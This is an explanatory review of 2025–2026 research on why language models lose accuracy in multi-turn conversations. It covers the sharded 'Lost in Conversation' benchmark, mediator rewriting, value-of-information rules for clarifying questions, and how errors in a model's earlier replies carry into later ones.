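Stronger models improve modestly when they keep a written state. In *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents*, Tao, Tao and Wang (2026) had models begin each response with a block listing the user's goals, the missing information and the constraints. The software removes this block before the user sees the reply and adds it to the next prompt, along with a structured record of tool results. In simulated customer service for a shop, GPT-5.5's score rose from 77.5% to 80.5%, and the share of tasks it completed in all four attempts rose from 46% to 51%.

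### Inferring the task and carrying it out

An assistant can fail because it misunderstood the task or because it could not do it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, express this as

P(*R* | *C*) = Σ_*I* P(*R* | *I*) × P(*I* | *C*),

where *C* is the conversation, *I* is a possible intent and *R* is the response. P(*I* | *C*) represents inferring the intent and P(*R* | *I*) represents carrying it out. For example, if a model identifies the right task 60% of the time, solves 90% of the tasks it identifies correctly, and never succeeds by accident, its success rate is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%.

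The formula assumes that once the model has inferred an intent, the rest of the conversation has no effect on the response. This is an approximation, because a model that has already written a faulty program may reuse parts of it even after correctly inferring the task.

To improve the inference, Liu and colleagues put a second language model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The method has four steps:

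1. **Collect pairs.** For five tasks of each type, take a conversation in which the assistant failed and a complete instruction with which it succeeded at the same task.
2. **Extract rules.** Have a language model compare the pairs and write general rules for turning such conversations into instructions.
3. **Rewrite.** Give the mediator these rules and the new conversation, and have it write one complete request in the user's voice.
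4. **Answer.** Send only this request to the assistant.

They tested it on a benchmark that reveals a complete instruction piece by piece over several turns. The tasks were writing code, querying databases, calling functions and solving mathematics problems. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Model | Complete instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator | Share of the loss recovered |
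|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

(The paper prints 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with the complete instruction, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator's benefit varied by task. It raised DeepSeek's score for function calls from 42.3 to 88.0, close to the 92.2 the model achieved with complete instructions. It raised the database score from 43.6 to 67.3, still far below the 94.4 achieved with complete instructions. Simply reminding the model of earlier facts helped much less. With GPT-4o-mini, a summary of the conversation raised the average only to 54.7, and the memory system Mem0 raised it to 56.5.

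### Can a larger model close the gap?

Liu and colleagues claim that larger models and better training cannot solve this problem by themselves. They argue that users leave things out, so the conversation does not contain enough information to identify their intent. A model must then fall back on what an average user would want, and a larger model only gets better at predicting the average user.

This is right for information that really is missing. If a laptop buyer is equally likely to have any of four budgets and has given no hint of which, the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, regardless of the model's size. But this can't fully explain their results, because the user has supplied every requirement by the last turn of the benchmark. Human annotators checked that the pieces together meant the same as the original instruction. Liu and colleagues themselves write that the model "usually has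 access to the raw information".

The mediator's success is also evidence against the claim. It reads the same conversation as the assistant, and its rules come from other tasks, so they cannot supply a requirement missing from the conversation. It still recovers more than half of the loss, so the conversation must have contained information that the assistant failed to use. A better model could in principle learn to use it.

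The rules also don't describe a particular user's habits, although the theory suggests they would. Under one rule, the mediator collects the numbers and relationships the user has provided and ignores the assistant's replies. The assistant then receives only the rewritten request, without its own earlier attempts, which may explain part of the improvement.

Liu and colleagues reanalysed published results on the benchmark and found a "relative performance degradation" of about 60% across models of different sizes. This figure must be the share of performance that the models kept, not the share they lost. In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, the three models kept 62%, 53% and 64% of their scores, so they lost between 36% and 47%. Zhang and colleagues also report that the original study of the benchmark found a 39% drop, which leaves 61%.

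A similar loss in every model tested would not show that the loss must stay the same. Dokme and Heck found large differences between models on a related skill, choosing the value that currently applies when a conversation mentions two. They used pairs of conversations that differed only in a final cue, and counted a pair as correct only if the model chose correctly in both. Qwen-7B got 2.7% of the pairs right and Llama-70B got 72.1%. These models differ in more than size, but the result is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on inferring what the user wants.

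### When to ask instead of guessing

If the user has never mentioned a budget, the model can assume a typical one or ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model should ask only when the expected benefit of the answer exceeds the burden of the question. In the restaurant example, suppose a suitable recommendation is worth 1, an unsuitable one is worth 0, and the burden of a question on the user's time and patience is *c*. Recommending a mid-priced restaurant immediately is worth 0.63 on average. Asking about the price range first is worth 1 − *c*, so asking is better if *c* is less than 0.37.

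The calculation changes if the user can correct a wrong recommendation. If a correction costs *d*, recommending immediately is worth

0.63 + 0.37 × (1 − *d*) = 1 − 0.37*d*,

and asking is better only if *c* is less than 0.37*d*. When a correction takes no more effort than answering a question, the model should guess, because the user will have to correct it only 37% of the time. If the model is about to pay for a non-refundable booking, a correction is very expensive and it should ask.

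REVOIR makes this calculation with language models. One model proposes several possible intents in ordinary language and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. The software then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, estimates how much better the assistant could act after each answer, and subtracts a penalty for asking. Like the older systems, REVOIR uses an explicit belief state, but its possible goals are sentences instead of slot values.

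Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR in a simulated kitchen, where the user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. When the model received examples of some users' preferences, it satisfied 59% of those users' preferences and 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked scored about six points lower than REVOIR. Without examples, REVOIR did about as well as that assistant while asking one eleventh as many questions.

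In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked fewer questions when the simulated user could correct its answers, consistent with the calculation. The other methods did not adapt. More reasoning did not consistently improve GPT-5.4-mini's answers, and the model asked very few questions at its higher reasoning settings.

By default, models rarely ask clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues took real requests to a commercial assistant and removed the words that made the goal clear. In some versions, they also removed many of the details. They gave the edited requests to seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models asked a question in 0.8% to 8.8% of cases when only the goal was vague, and in 1.2% to 10.8% when details were missing too.

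Models often fail to ask for clarification even when they can recognize an ambiguity. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked to judge whether such questions were ambiguous, most models called 60% to 80% of them ambiguous. When given only the questions, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. But most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so the 60% to 80% figure overstates how well they recognized ambiguity.

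Conflicts with an earlier request are harder to notice. Wang and colleagues, who devised the family trip example, found that 16 models pointed out such a conflict in 19.8% of their replies on average, and the best model did so in 31.7%. Telling the models to check for conflicts raised the average only to 25%.

Telling a model to ask more questions produces many unnecessary ones. Given this instruction, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions on 38.4% of Zhang and colleagues' requests with a vague goal, but also on 42.8% of the complete requests. Models also sometimes treat a clear question as ambiguous. According to *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), this can happen when a model's answers vary because it does not know the facts, and it wrongly attributes the variation to the question.

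Training worked much better. Zhang and colleagues rewarded Qwen for questions that uncovered missing information and led to a better final answer. After training, Qwen asked questions in response to 88.4% of requests with a vague goal, 91.2% of those that also lacked details, and only 5.2% of complete requests.

The answers improved too, though only partly because the model asked questions. Zhang and colleagues scored how well each final answer covered what the user had originally requested, from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.38 to 0.67 for the vaguest requests, from 0.49 to 0.64 for those with only a vague goal, and from 0.58 to 0.74 for complete requests, about which the model seldom asked anything. Because scores for complete requests rose about as much as scores for requests with only a vague goal, the training may have helped the latter mainly by improving the answers themselves. The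 simulated user also answered every relevant question helpfully, which real users may not do.

Liu and colleagues argue that guessing early is a reasonable response to an incomplete request, since users expect an immediate answer. The restaurant calculation supports this as long as the user corrects wrong guesses. But after a wrong guess, the simulated user in their benchmark reveals the next requirement without mentioning the mistake.

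## What happens when a task is revealed over several turns

The benchmark in which the simulated user ignores wrong guesses comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025). They gave language models the same instructions both as one complete request and in pieces over several messages. The models scored 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. They published a revised version in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, where it won a best paper award, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*.

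### Splitting an instruction into pieces

One of the instructions is a school mathematics problem in which Jay is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister. He makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. He loses 8 an hour to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

Laban and colleagues split this problem into five pieces, which they call shards:

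1. The user wants to know how long Jay needs to get ready.
2. The fight is against his sister.
3. Jay's speed is 20 snowballs an hour.
4. His target is 60.
5. Every 15 minutes, 2 snowballs melt.

The first piece always states the goal, and the others can follow in any order. A test conversation that reveals an instruction this way is called a sharded conversation. A model that answers after the fourth piece will probably give 60 / 20 = 3 hours, and must change that answer when the fifth piece arrives.

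GPT-4o generated the pieces, and two of the researchers reviewed every set by hand. They also tested each set with all its pieces in one message, both in the original order and shuffled. If either version scored below 80% of the original instruction's score, they discarded the set.

The experiments compare five conditions:

| Condition | What the user sends |
|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message |
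| Concatenated | All the pieces as a bulleted list in one message |
| Sharded | One piece per message |
| Recap | One piece per message, then a last message that repeats every piece |
| Snowball | One new piece per message, together with all the earlier ones |

(The name "snowball" refers to the growing messages.) The concatenated condition is the control. It uses the same wording as the sharded condition, so if splitting the task had lost information, scores would fall in both conditions.

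### The simulated user and the scoring

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It receives the whole instruction and the conversation so far, chooses the piece that fits best, and rewords it slightly. If the assistant asks how fast Jay works, GPT-4o-mini can reply with the third piece, but it reveals at most one piece per message, however many questions the assistant asks.

The same model also sorts each of the assistant's replies into one of seven categories, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an attempt at an answer. When a reply contains an answer, the software extracts and scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or no pieces are left, and it receives the score of its best answer. A model therefore gets up to five attempts at Jay's problem in the sharded condition but only one in the full condition.

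Laban and colleagues checked a sample of these conversations by hand and judged about 98% of them valid. They gave the assistant being tested only the background it needed, such as a description of the database, and did not tell it that the user would reveal the task gradually.

The benchmark has about 600 instructions for six tasks:

- **Code:** write a Python function.
- **Database:** write a query in SQL, the standard database language.
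- **Actions:** write calls to other programs, for example to play songs by two artists for set lengths of time.
- **Math:** solve a school problem like Jay's.
- **Data-to-text:** write a caption for a table.
- **Summary:** summarize about twenty documents and cite them.

In the first four tasks, a right answer scores 100 and a wrong one scores 0. Captions and summaries can score anywhere from 0 to 100. The researchers tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best available in early 2025. They ran every instruction ten times in each of the three main conditions (full, concatenated and sharded). These runs produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

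### Aptitude and unreliability

Ten runs of the same instruction can give ten different scores. Laban and colleagues summarize the scores *S*₁, … *S*ₙ for one instruction with three numbers:

average performance *P* = (*S*₁ + … + *S*ₙ) / *n*

aptitude *A* = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability *U* = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude measures how well the model does when a conversation goes well, and unreliability is the gap between good and bad runs. The researchers calculate all three metrics for each instruction and then average over instructions.

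The paper's example has ten instructions, each run ten times. Given the full instructions, a model always solves nine of them and never solves the tenth, so *P* = 90, *A* = 90 and *U* = 0. In sharded conversations, *P* falls to 60. This could happen because the model now always solves six instructions and never solves the other four, which gives *A* = 60 and *U* = 0. It could also happen because the model solves each of the nine instructions in only six or seven runs out of ten, which leaves *A* at 90 and raises *U* to 90.

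These measures are coarse for tasks with right and wrong answers. An instruction the model gets right in two runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100, the same as one it gets right in all ten, so high aptitude means only that the model sometimes succeeds.

### How large the loss was

The table shows the average scores of the 15 models. (Two of them could not fit the summary task into their context windows.)

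| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Loss from full to sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 72 | 66 | 51 | 30% |
| Database | 88 | 81 | 36 | 59% |
| Actions | 90 | 89 | 51 | 44% |
| Math | 87 | 86 | 60 | 31% |
| Data-to-text | 36 | 36 | 24 | 32% |
| Summary | 22 | 21 | 14 | 36% |

Scores fell in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. The exception was Cohere's Command A, whose captions improved by 0.2 points. Models kept about 95% of their performance when all the pieces were in one message, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the multi-turn loss. The researchers had helped to ensure this by discarding instructions if splitting them lowered performance by more than 20%, but the actual loss of about 5% was well below that limit.

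Better models did not lose a clearly smaller share of their performance. Llama 3.1 8B lost 37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 36%. The two reasoning models had similar losses, 36% for o3 and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The loss could also vary widely between tasks for the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 78 to 66 in code, but from 95 to 33 in actions.

The paper gives three different figures for the overall loss. The 39% is a relative loss, calculated by dividing each sharded score by the corresponding full score and averaging the results. The introduction instead describes a fall of 25 points, from 90% to 65%. That would be a relative loss of only 28%, so it can't be the same average. The published scores average 67 with full instructions and 40 in sharded conversations. This 27-point difference is close to the one in the introduction, but both of the introduction's scores are too high,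 and the paper does not explain where they come from. The caption of the first figure in the 2025 version gives a loss of 35%. The 2026 version has 39% in the same place, so the 35% was probably a mistake or an older result.

Most of the change was in unreliability. Average aptitude fell from about 76 to 65, or roughly 15%, while average unreliability rose from about 24 to 50, or 112%. With the same model and instruction, a good sharded conversation typically scored 50 points more than a bad one. Some of this follows from the scoring, because a model that went from solving every instruction ten times out of ten to six times out of ten would lose no aptitude by this measure. Still, the result shows that models can do these tasks when the requirements are spread out.

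Splitting an instruction in two was enough to cause much of the increase in unreliability. The researchers took 31 long instructions and divided each into anywhere from two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with the complete instruction, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. They conclude that the number of pieces makes little difference once there is more than one, which fits the results for GPT-4o-mini better than those for GPT-4o.

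However, splitting a task across several turns does not by itself harm performance. In a seventh task, the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, and the assistant translated everything it had received so far. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did as well as when they received the whole document at once. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of the earlier ones, whereas learning that Jay's snowballs melt changes the entire answer.

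### Why the models failed

Laban and colleagues looked for causes in the conversation records, and the most striking pattern was that models scored lower when they attempted an answer early. They could study this only in code and math, because in the other tasks models nearly always attempted an answer in the first turn. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is a correlation, and the instructions that led models to wait may also have been easier. But early attempts give a model more chances to be right, so one would otherwise expect them to raise the score.

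A model that answers before it has all the requirements must fill the gaps with assumptions. In Jay's problem, the answer of 3 hours assumes that no snowballs melt. The researchers argue that models fail to drop such assumptions when the user supplies the real requirement. As evidence, they note that answers grew longer with each attempt, and the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to complete instructions. Even correct programs were longer, averaging 850 characters compared with 668. This suggests that models add to their old answers when they should start again. Experiments that edit the assistant's earlier replies test this more directly.

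Longer replies also went with lower scores, except in actions, where the shortest replies did worst. For each model and instruction, Laban and colleagues ranked the ten sharded conversations by the average length of the assistant's replies. In code, the fifth with the shortest replies scored 55.3 and the fifth with the longest scored 42.5. In database queries, the scores were 43.8 and 31.3. The researchers suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with the user's requirements. Successful conversations may also have shorter replies because they end sooner, since a conversation stops at the first correct answer and answers grow longer as it goes on.

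The fourth proposed cause is that models neglect the middle turns. In the summary task, the user supplies new documents in each message, and the citations show which ones the model used. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from the latest message and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third. Stronger models neglected the middle less. The researchers could measure this only in the summary task, which has by far the longest inputs, so this neglect may contribute little to the failures in a five-message problem like Jay's.

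### Repeating the requirements

If models failed because they lost track of earlier messages, repeating those messages should help. Laban and colleagues tried this with two models on the four tasks that have right and wrong answers.

| Model | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Recap | Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

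Recap recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Snowball recovered 31% and 18%, though the paper puts its benefit at 15–20%. Recap had an unfair advantage because it depends on knowing which message is the last, which is impossible in a live conversation with a real user. According to the 2026 version, the recap message also told the model that its earlier answers had been wrong.

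In both the recap and concatenated conditions, the last message contains every requirement. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when the list of requirements was the only message but 76.6 with recap, even though recap gave it several extra attempts. Forgetting the requirements can't explain this difference. Something earlier in the conversation must have made the task harder, probably the model's own replies.

Warning the model did little to help. The researchers added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt saying that the user might not provide everything at once and that the model could ask for clarification. Its average score rose from 59.1 to 60.2. Its score on code tasks rose by about 7 points, but its score on action tasks fell by 6.

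Another possible remedy is to reduce the randomness of sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. With full instructions, a temperature of 0 lowered GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In sharded conversations, unreliability was still about 30 for both models, even with the assistant and the simulated user both at 0. Output can still vary at that setting, partly because of the rounding differences described earlier. One changed token may not matter in a single reply, but in a conversation it can lead to a different first answer, which can change the user's next message and the model's second answer.

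When a conversation has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues advise asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then pasting the result into a new chat. This turns a sharded conversation into something like the concatenated condition. The mediator that Liu and colleagues placed between the user and the assistant automates the same idea.

### Results with newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%. The largest gains were in Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%, compared with an average of 30% in the original test, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already lost only 16%. The Decoder says the new test compares sharded with concatenated conversations. If the 33% is measured against concatenated conversations,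 part of the improvement comes from the change of baseline, because models already lose a little in that condition.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the six tasks on five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and xAI's Grok 4.5. It used 627 instructions and weighted the tasks equally. The table shows how many points out of 100 each model lost between full and sharded conversations.

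| Model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

These numbers are not directly comparable with the 27 points of the original study. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and scored only the final answer, so a model got no credit for a correct answer that it later spoiled. Such differences can matter a lot. GPT-4o lost 19 points here but 28 in the original study, when that study's six tasks are averaged in the same way.

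The comparison within the table is safer. Under identical conditions, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 29% fewer points than GPT-4o, which is good evidence that the problem has shrunk but not gone away. A high score with complete instructions did not reliably predict a smaller loss in sharded conversations. Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions, yet it lost more than GPT-5.6 Luna in sharded conversations.

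The pattern of losses across tasks has changed less than the average loss. Li and colleagues found relatively large losses in actions and database queries for all five models, and these were also the two worst tasks in 2025. Losses in code and math depended much more on the model. Losses were moderate for captions and smallest for summaries, partly because losses are measured in points and the original models averaged only 22 out of 100 on summaries, so their scores could not fall far. Progress is clearest in code, and the largest remaining losses are in tasks that require an exact query or command.

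Training can remove much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to hold back until the last turn and then answer as it would have answered the complete instruction. The method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B in sharded conversations from 44.7% to 71.7%. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers and for declining to answer when they lacked information. Performance on the benchmark rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and the rate at which models correctly declined to answer from 33.5% to 73.4%.

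These gains support the view that premature answers hurt performance. They also show that rereading a transcript does not necessarily cause the loss, because the trained model still rereads the transcript and only its weights have changed. But a model can also improve on this benchmark by learning that the first message is always incomplete and more information always follows. In an ordinary chat, such a model might wait for more information when the user has already given all of it.

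### How closely the test resembles real conversations

The 2026 version describes the experiment as a "stress test", not a measurement of how models behave with real users. One reason is that the assistant can't know that more information is coming. Nobody could answer the opening question about Jay, so a good assistant should ask for details. But another instruction begins with a request for a function that checks whether an account balance ever falls below zero. That looks like a complete task, so writing the function immediately is reasonable. The failure comes later, when the model doesn't revise its work properly.

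The simulated user also does little to help the assistant revise its answer. A person who read that Jay needs 3 hours might reply that this is wrong because it leaves out the melting snowballs, while the simulated user will usually just mention that some snowballs melt. Laban and colleagues noticed a few messages that openly corrected the assistant, but the simulator's instructions did not encourage them. The recap condition suggests that plain correction would help somewhat, though it doesn't separate the effect of correction from that of repetition. A newer test, *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), adds messages in which the user accepts or rejects a proposed change.

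Real users do leave things out. Laban and colleagues cite a study in which people who had to get a chatbot to solve a task passed on the researchers' entire instruction only 34% of the time. But few people would reveal a problem like Jay's in five separate messages. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applies the method to assistants that answer from retrieved documents, and even instructs its simulated user to be "inherently lazy" and provide only minimal information. The experiment with two pieces partly answers the objection that these simulated users are unrealistic, since it also found a large loss, but it used unusually complex instructions and only two models.

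In other respects, the simulated user is easier to deal with than a person. It always states the goal in its first message, eventually supplies everything the task requires, and never changes its mind or gives up. Laban and colleagues therefore believe their results underestimate the loss in real conversations.

A more realistic simulator provides some evidence for this. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) kept the same instructions but replaced GPT-4o with UserLM-8b, a model trained to write like a user. The resulting conversations differed more from one another and used more varied words, and the assistant scored lower. But UserLM-8b is also a simulation, and before *SimulatorArena* (2025), no benchmark systematically checked whether simulated users are good substitutes for people in such tests. Real users can also reduce the loss by pointing out an error, editing their first message or starting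 a new chat. The experiments show that models handle gradually revealed requirements worse than complete ones, but they don't measure how often this spoils an ordinary conversation.

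## How a model's earlier replies affect its later ones

A model's earlier replies are part of its later input, so it can later treat one of its own guesses as an established fact. In Jay's snowball problem, the role marker shows that the answer of 3 hours came from the assistant, but nothing shows that the answer was based on a guess.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real conversation in which a user asked for code to plot data with UMAP, a method for drawing data with many dimensions on a flat page. GPT-5.2 chose to measure distances between data points with the Jaccard metric, which compares sets of labels. Two turns later the user wrote "Use TSNE instead", referring to a similar method. GPT-5.2 rewrote the code for t-SNE but kept the Jaccard metric, which according to the paper does not work with that software. When the researchers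 removed GPT-5.2's earlier replies from the context, the new code did not use the metric.

### The effect of a single word

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this influence in 22 open-weight models. Each conversation contained two yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong wrote either "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured how this one word changed the second:

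coupling = log-odds of "yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "yes" after a first "No".

A coupling of 1 means the log-odds of a second "yes", log(P(yes) / P(no)), are 1 higher after a first "Yes" than after a first "No". For example, if the probability of a second "yes" is 50% after a first "No", it is 73% after a first "Yes". A negative coupling means a second "yes" is less likely after a first "Yes" than after a first "No".

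Armstrong subtracted the activations at "No" from those at "Yes" and found that the difference pointed in a similar direction for questions on quite different topics. Removing this shared direction from the activations left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. In the 19 assistant-trained models, removing a random direction left at least 75%. Much of the influence therefore seems to pass through a general yes-or-no signal that affects how the model processes later tokens.

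It is reasonable for a model's later answers to depend somewhat on its earlier ones. In the main test, the model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult in a survey, and someone who calls chess a sport may well think it is physically demanding. Staying consistent with the first answer does more harm when that answer is wrong.

### How mistakes repeat

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong solutions into conversations, either as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's earlier reply, and left them uncorrected. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% on geometry problems and 40% on programming problems. The wrong answers did not have to be plausible, since if a model always solved a geometry problem, the mistake was a random number from 0 to 100. In tests on small models, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number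 of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

A mistake can still affect later replies after it has been corrected. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that failed attempts in the context lowered the performance of 11 models by 10% to 20%, and that new attempts had errors similar in structure to the old ones. This happened even when the model received feedback or had itself correctly identified the failed attempt as wrong.

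Errors in a model's earlier replies can make its later ones less accurate, and larger models are not necessarily less susceptible to this. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted different numbers of errors into a model's history and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower when the history contained more errors, and the length of the context did not fully explain the drop. Among models that do not reason before answering, increasing model size did not solve the problem.

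One possible reason is that models rely on their earlier replies at the expense of other evidence. Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Conversation*, tested this with questions about videos, giving the clues either all at once or one per turn. The video frames stayed in the context in both cases. The researchers greyed out the frames showing the relevant events and compared this with greying out the same number of other frames. With all the clues in one message, greying out the relevant frames lowered seven models' accuracy by an average of 15.0 points more than greying out the others. With one clue per turn, the difference was only 5.7 points, so the answers depended much less on the video. The difference rose to 13.7 points when the researchers deleted the models' earlier replies.

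In a related test, deleting those replies also raised accuracy in all six models, by 2.4 to 12.1 points. For the four models with comparable figures, this recovered 27% to 83% of the accuracy lost by spreading the clues over several turns. The rest of the loss must have other causes, such as the splitting of the user's request.

### Real conversations with less history

These experiments used planted errors or artificial tasks. Huang and colleagues instead took 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 turns from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. Four models (Qwen3-4B, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5.2) answered each user message after the first, once with the full history and once with each of four reduced versions. GPT-5 then compared the answers for quality and how well they stayed on topic. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well or better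 without the full history.

| History the model received | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the last user message and reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The summaries and the last exchange often matched the full history with roughly an eighth of the context. The standard for a match was generous, though, because it included cases where the full history was clearly better, as long as the confidence intervals for the two win rates were no more than 10 percentage points apart.

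Models need so little history partly because people often change the subject. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the later user messages and found that 36.4% were self-contained. For example, one user asked for a description of an unmade Christopher Nolan film and then for an outline of an unmade Wes Anderson film. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback, such as "Use Python instead of Java", and 33.1% referred to something earlier without giving concrete feedback. For Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, removing the assistant's replies had little effect on answers to self-contained requests but made answers to follow-ups worse. Even on follow-ups, the answers written without the replies won about 40% of the comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2.

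All these results depend on the judgment of a language model, GPT-5. One of the researchers checked 80 comparisons of quality and agreed with GPT-5 on 74 (92.5%), which is reassuring, but the sample is small. The results also depended on what GPT-5 could read. When it saw only the user's messages instead of the whole conversation, the placeholder version often did about as well as the full history. GPT-5 may have favoured answers that resembled the earlier replies when it could see them, or missed errors that it couldn't detect without them.

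The set-up has other weaknesses. In the main experiment, the earlier replies came from the original conversations, so the models mostly read another model's words labelled as their own. A second experiment used each model's own replies, and the placeholder version again often matched the full history. Qwen3-4B also had only 1,024 tokens for its reasoning and answer together, and some of its replies stopped mid-sentence, according to the judge. Summaries made the four models' replies about 25% shorter, so part of the summaries' advantage may be that more answers were complete.

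Huang and colleagues also estimated how often earlier replies do harm by having Claude Haiku 4.5 look for errors, habits or assumptions that GPT-5.2 had carried over from its earlier replies. Haiku flagged 104 of 729 replies (14.3%), across 59 of 150 conversations. Most often, GPT-5.2 had continued an earlier task or style when the user wanted something else. False facts carried over too. In another conversation, Qwen3-4B wrongly listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* as novels with child narrators, then repeated both in an abstract for which the user had supplied new text.

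To test whether the length of the history caused the problems, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with random encyclopedia passages of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. None of the flagged problems they retested reappeared. This is good evidence against length as the main cause, but the perfect result may partly reflect two other factors. The passages contained no earlier mistake to repeat, and some errors might have disappeared in any second attempt. In one case GPT-5.2 apologized for the inserted text, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

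### Replacing all the replies or just one

Li and colleagues compared five models on the benchmark of gradually revealed tasks, where they could score answers without relying on a judge's opinion. In finished conversations, they replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged." and had the same model write the last reply again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

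This small average combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 0.223 in tasks that required calls to other programs but fell by 0.133 in coding tasks. Four of the models improved on average, while DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149. In tasks with right and wrong answers, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

The placeholder itself may cause some of the errors. When Suresh and colleagues replaced earlier replies with "Noted.", four of six models improved, but Kimi-VL-A3B's accuracy fell from 20.8% to 7.9%, and it answered "Noted." in most of its final turns.

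"Acknowledged." is also much shorter than a normal reply, so Li and colleagues repeated it until it had as many words as the original. On 264 conversations, the short version raised scores by 0.069 and the long version by 0.068. A shorter history therefore does not explain the gain. (They matched the number of words, and the number of tokens could still differ.)

A second control tested whether the model had merely benefited from another attempt. For 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, the researchers also had it rewrite the last reply with the history unchanged. The version with "Acknowledged." scored 0.358 higher than this second attempt. The gain is much larger than 0.027 because the model had done badly in these conversations, which left far more room for improvement.

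Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than with the complete instruction, and this selection affects their result. They replaced one assistant reply at a time, replayed the user's later messages and let the model write all its later replies again. In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one of these replacements improved the final score. In 100 of those 151, more than one reply had this effect when replaced on its own.

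The 63.7% figure doesn't show how often a single bad reply ruins a conversation, because the selection excluded conversations that had gone well, and a task scored as completely wrong can only stay the same or improve. Each conversation also had about six chances to improve. If every new attempt had a 15% chance of success regardless of what the researchers replaced, at least one of six would succeed in 1 − 0.85⁶ ≈ 62% of conversations.

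The study's control shows that chance does not explain all of the improvement. On the 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, replacing one reply improved the final score by an average of 0.085 more than replaying the conversation unedited. Of 219 replacements, 57 did better than the unedited replay, 127 made no difference and 35 did worse. Some replies do cause later failures, but it is unclear from this control how many of the 151 improvements were due to the edit.

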